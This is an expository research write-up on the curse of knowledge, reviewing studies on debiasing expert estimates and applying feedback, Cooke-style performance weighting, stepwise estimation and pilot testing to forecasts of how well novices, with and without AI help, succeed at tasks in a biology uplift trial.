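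In *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (2020), Damen and colleagues tested whether telling readers to consider another person's point of view helps them judge what that person will understand. In one story, a man attends a dull dance class and then leaves a friend a voicemail saying he can't think of a better way to spend his Tuesday evenings. The friend has no reason to suspect sarcasm, but readers who know about the class tend to expect her to notice it. Drawing readers' attention to the friend's point of view, before or during the task, did not reduce this error. In one version, the researchers asked readers what the friend knew and corrected wrong answers, but readers still expected her to hear the sarcasm. Similarly, a biologist may know that a novice has never grown cells and still misjudge how well the novice will do.

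Incentives have done little better. In experiments with auditors and business students, *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (Kennedy, 1993) found that accountability, which means having to justify one's judgments to others, did not reduce the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder cite this work as a test of rewards and punishments, but Kennedy tested accountability.

Hell and colleagues tested whether a cash prize helps people remember their own answers accurately. They asked 59 biology students general questions, such as how long a banknote is, and a week later showed them the correct answers and asked them to recall their own. They promised 28 of the students a chance to win 25 German marks for accurate recall. Those students' memories leaned less towards the correct answers than the other students' did, but the difference could have been due to chance. The students whom Camerer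 and colleagues paid for accurate guesses also remained biased.

Kennedy distinguishes two causes of error. Some biases arise because people save effort, and accountability can reduce these by making people work harder. For example, it eliminated business students' tendency to give too much weight to the latest information. The curse of knowledge arises from the information people have and how they use it, and accountability doesn't change what they know. This fits Tullis and Feder's finding that judges lack good cues about novices. A virologist who has never seen an unsupervised beginner won't gain better cues by thinking for an hour instead of a minute.

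Two techniques did better. Hell and colleagues found that students remembered their original answers more accurately if they had written down a reason for each one at the time. A biologist's old notebooks might help her in the same way if she recorded her failures while learning. Blank and colleagues report that asking people to imagine how things could have turned out differently has sometimes reduced hindsight bias. In a later audit experiment, explaining why a particular outcome might not happen eliminated the curse of knowledge.

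Before giving her estimate, a biologist could likewise list reasons why most novices would fail. This might remind her of difficulties she knows about but had not considered. It would also tend to lower every estimate, including those that were already right or too low, so researchers would need to test it on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

### Showing judges how people performed

In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) then tested feedback with the same kind of voicemail stories. They asked 142 students to rate twice how the friend would take each message, from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic). Between the two ratings, one group learned how accurate its first rating was, another read what the friend did next, such as looking forward to joining the class, and a third got no feedback.

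The right answer for the sarcastic messages was always 1. On these messages, the second ratings averaged 1.8 among students who had received accuracy scores, 1.6 among those who had read the continued story and 3.8 among those who had received no feedback. Only the students who had read the continued story rated the sarcastic and sincere messages alike, so their extra knowledge no longer affected their answers.

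Accuracy scores seemed to help more with new stories. Across all the stories, students' first ratings, given before any feedback on that story, averaged 2.7 in the group with scores, 3.9 in the group with continued stories and 4.3 in the group without feedback. Students who saw scores may simply have noticed that low ratings were always right. A biologist who learns from one hard trial that her estimates were too high could similarly start giving low estimates, and then underestimate novices on an easy task.

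A biologist can learn from a success rate how wrong her estimate was, but not why. Novices' laboratory notebooks record what they did. In the Active Site trial, the notebooks showed that many people requested the right pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Researchers could test whether this detail improves estimates by giving some biologists only the success rates and others the notebooks too, and then comparing their estimates for a new task.

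Examiners who set pass marks by the Angoff method often get feedback of this kind. They estimate how borderline candidates will do on each question, see how candidates actually did, and then revise their estimates. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008) separated the effect of seeing the results from the effect of discussion. Seven experts in fitness teaching made estimates at home for two tests of anatomy and physiology. They then discussed one test without seeing any results, and the other while they could see what percentage of all candidates had answered each question correctly.

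| | Discussion only | Discussion and results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates changed per examiner | 5.1 of 27 | 11.3 of 28 |
| Correlation with true difficulty, before | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with true difficulty, after | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Pass mark, before and after | 21, 21 | 20, 19 |
| Borderline candidates' average mark | 17.9 | 17.6 |

Discussion alone changed little. Once the examiners had the results, their average error on each question shrank by 2.6 percentage points, and they became better at telling hard questions from easy ones. This ability improved much more than their calibration, perhaps because the chairperson told them that the results were a good guide to which questions were harder but that their estimates need not match the figures. They still expected too much of borderline candidates. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there was only one small panel and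 the two tests differed from the start.

Judges may also trust such results too readily. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave examiners for a medical licensing exam accurate results for some questions and altered results for others. The examiners changed their estimates substantially in both cases. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis and Clauser, 2014) found that the pass marks of all 18 panels changed significantly after the examiners saw candidates' results, and that the examiners generally agreed with one another more. Misleading results would presumably have increased agreement too.

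Unlike biologists, examiners also see results for the same questions they are judging. If evaluators had such results for a laboratory task, they wouldn't need a biologist's estimate. Feedback is useful to evaluators only if results from one task improve estimates for another, which the exam studies did not test.

### The second forecasting survey

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried giving biologists feedback. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters one another's forecasts and the results of the Active Site trial, then questioned them again. 65 of the original 77 forecasters replied.

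The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how various results from a future trial would affect the risk, their answers were much closer together than before.

Most forecasters also lowered their expectations of novices with AI. The median forecast was that 7% of these novices would complete all three core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and the middle half of forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%.

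The forecasters agreed more after the feedback, but they may not have become more accurate. Suppose three people estimate 5%, 20% and 65% for a task at which 30% of novices succeed. Their average is 30%, which is correct. If they read one another's answers and move to 9%, 10% and 11%, they nearly agree, but their average falls to 10%, which is 20 points too low.

The forecasters may have kept their 7% forecast too close to the 5.2% they had just seen. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that AI models give more accurate advice than they did in 2025. If better advice doubled the share of novices who finish, a repeat would find about 10%, which is above the middle half of forecasts. A single repeat would still be a weak test, because if the true rate were 7% and the AI group again had 77 people, chance alone could produce any result from about 1% to 13%.

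Because the forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts together, the survey can't separate the effects of the two. A future survey could show some forecasters only the results and others only the forecasts, then score both groups' predictions for a trial whose results nobody has seen.

### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

Evaluators can also give more weight to experts who have been accurate before. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this that analysts have used to assess hazards such as volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. Experts first answer questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each, they give a median estimate, a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being above the truth, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being below it.

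If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between her low values and medians, 45% between her medians and high values, and 5% above her high values. To measure how far she is from this pattern, the analyst calculates

*D* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four bands

where *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the expected share of answers in a band and *s* is the actual share. An empty band adds nothing. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert who judged uncertainty perfectly would get a *D* at least this large by chance, which the analyst approximates with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

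An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy score falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

Suppose two biologists estimate a range for novices' success rate on each of ten harmless tasks, and trials have already measured the actual rates. Expert A's ranges are typically about 45 percentage points wide, and Expert B's are about 20.

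| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True rates below the low value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the low value and the median | 4 | 6 |
| Between the median and the high value | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0 | 0 |
| *D* | 1.50 | 5.75 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.683 | 0.124 |
| Information score | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Share of the weight | 75% | 25% |

B's ranges are more informative, but she tends to overestimate novices, so A gets three times her weight.

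For a new task, A's low value, median and high value are 5%, 20% and 50%, and B's are 30%, 40% and 50%. The method combines the probabilities the two experts give to each possible success rate. A thinks there is a 65% chance that the rate is 30% or less. This is the 50% chance she gives to rates below her median, plus a third of the 45% chance that the method spreads evenly between 20% and 50%. B gives the same outcome a 5% chance. Combining them gives

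0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.50

so the combined median is a success rate of 30%. With equal weights it would be 35%.

The weights can depend heavily on a single question. If one of the two true rates above B's median had instead been below her low value, her accuracy would drop from 0.124 to 0.011, her share of the weight would drop to about 3%, and the combined median would be 21%.

Known success rates for novices are also scarce. The Active Site trial gives rates for five tasks, but all come from the same participants, and experts may already have read the results. If the ten tasks were all hard, the method would reward experts who always give low estimates, and those experts might do badly on an easy task.

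Parry and colleagues came close to this method when they scored forecasters on 12 questions that the trial had settled, but they used the scores to see whether the most accurate forecasters held different views about risk, not to weight forecasts of novices' success. To test whether weighting helps, researchers would need to score experts on one set of tasks and compare weighted and unweighted estimates on another.

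### Choosing other judges

Hinds's results suggest that people who learned a skill recently may predict better than experts. In an exam study by Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015), judges answered 45 questions themselves before estimating how candidates would do, and they gave significantly lower estimates for the questions they had got wrong. Judges who still find a task hard may therefore be less likely to overestimate others. However, Margolis and colleagues compared the estimates with the judges' own answers, so the lower estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

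An evaluator could use this effect by asking a biologist to try a technique that is new to her before she estimates how well novices will do at it. Her own success rate would probably be too high to use as the estimate, because she has general laboratory habits that novices lack.

Laboratory instructors have watched many beginners attempt the same tasks, including those who later gave up biology. But teaching experience did not prevent errors in the exam studies. Examiners on Novaković's panel still overestimated borderline candidates after the chairperson suggested they think about students they had taught. Instructors also mostly see students who have a written method and someone to ask. An instructor whose students sometimes work without help would be a better choice than one who corrects every mistake as it happens.

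Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts in the first survey, but they have no bench experience to help them judge which of two techniques is harder. An evaluator could ask instructors to describe where beginners get stuck, then give those descriptions to superforecasters, who would set the percentages. The surveys of the Active Site trial compared groups of judges but did not test this approach.

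### Estimating one step at a time

Asking experts for a separate estimate at each step can reveal mistakes that are hidden in an overall estimate. In the AI group of the Active Site trial, 16% of people assembled the DNA, but 41% of those with a workable plan did.

Suppose an expert estimates 95% for each of three planning steps (requesting materials, using the correct pieces and using a suitable method) and 19% for the laboratory work. Her overall estimate is also 16%, so it looks exactly right, but she has wrongly attributed nearly all the difficulty to the laboratory work. She would therefore predict that if AI gave everyone a correct plan, success would rise only to 19%. The trial's figures suggest that it could rise to as much as 41% if people who had the wrong plan are as good at the manual work as those who had the right one.

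Hong and colleagues recommend measuring progress step by step because this detects effects of AI that don't appear in final success rates. Researchers could also use the study's records to score experts' estimates for each step. But step-by-step estimates could make the overall forecast worse, because slight overestimates at each step combine into a large one. Experts also leave out steps, although cognitive task analysis can recover many of them. A sensible test would be to ask experts for both an overall estimate and an estimate for each step, then see whether the overall estimate or the combined step estimates are closer to the result.

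### Pilots with real novices

A pilot gives evaluators information about the novices themselves, which the other remedies try to replace. Biologists have used this remedy most directly, though it did not prevent the errors in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and consulted experts before choosing their planned success rates. They write that the tasks may have been "considerably more challenging for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing suggested". They suggest running larger pilots or giving participants more time to finish.

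Small pilots cannot measure low success rates precisely. If none of ten novices completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit. Such a pilot could not have distinguished Active Site's planned rate of 18.8% from the actual 6.6%. If none of 50 novices succeeded, the limit would be about 6%, but that pilot would be about two-thirds the size of one arm of the trial.

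Evaluators could save work by piloting one task and using the result to correct an expert's estimates for the others, but only if her errors are similar from task to task. The designers' planned success rate for keeping cells alive without AI was 2 percentage points too low, while their rates for assembling DNA and producing virus were 40 and 30 points too high. If they had piloted only the cell task, even a perfectly accurate result would have led them to leave their other estimates almost unchanged.

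Pilots of each main task would have been more likely to catch these errors. If the true success rate for assembling DNA without AI is 18%, three or four novices in a pilot of 20 would be expected to succeed, while the designers' rate implied about twelve. Even a pilot this small would have shown that the designers' rate was far too high, provided that the novices had the same time and materials as in the trial and no more help.
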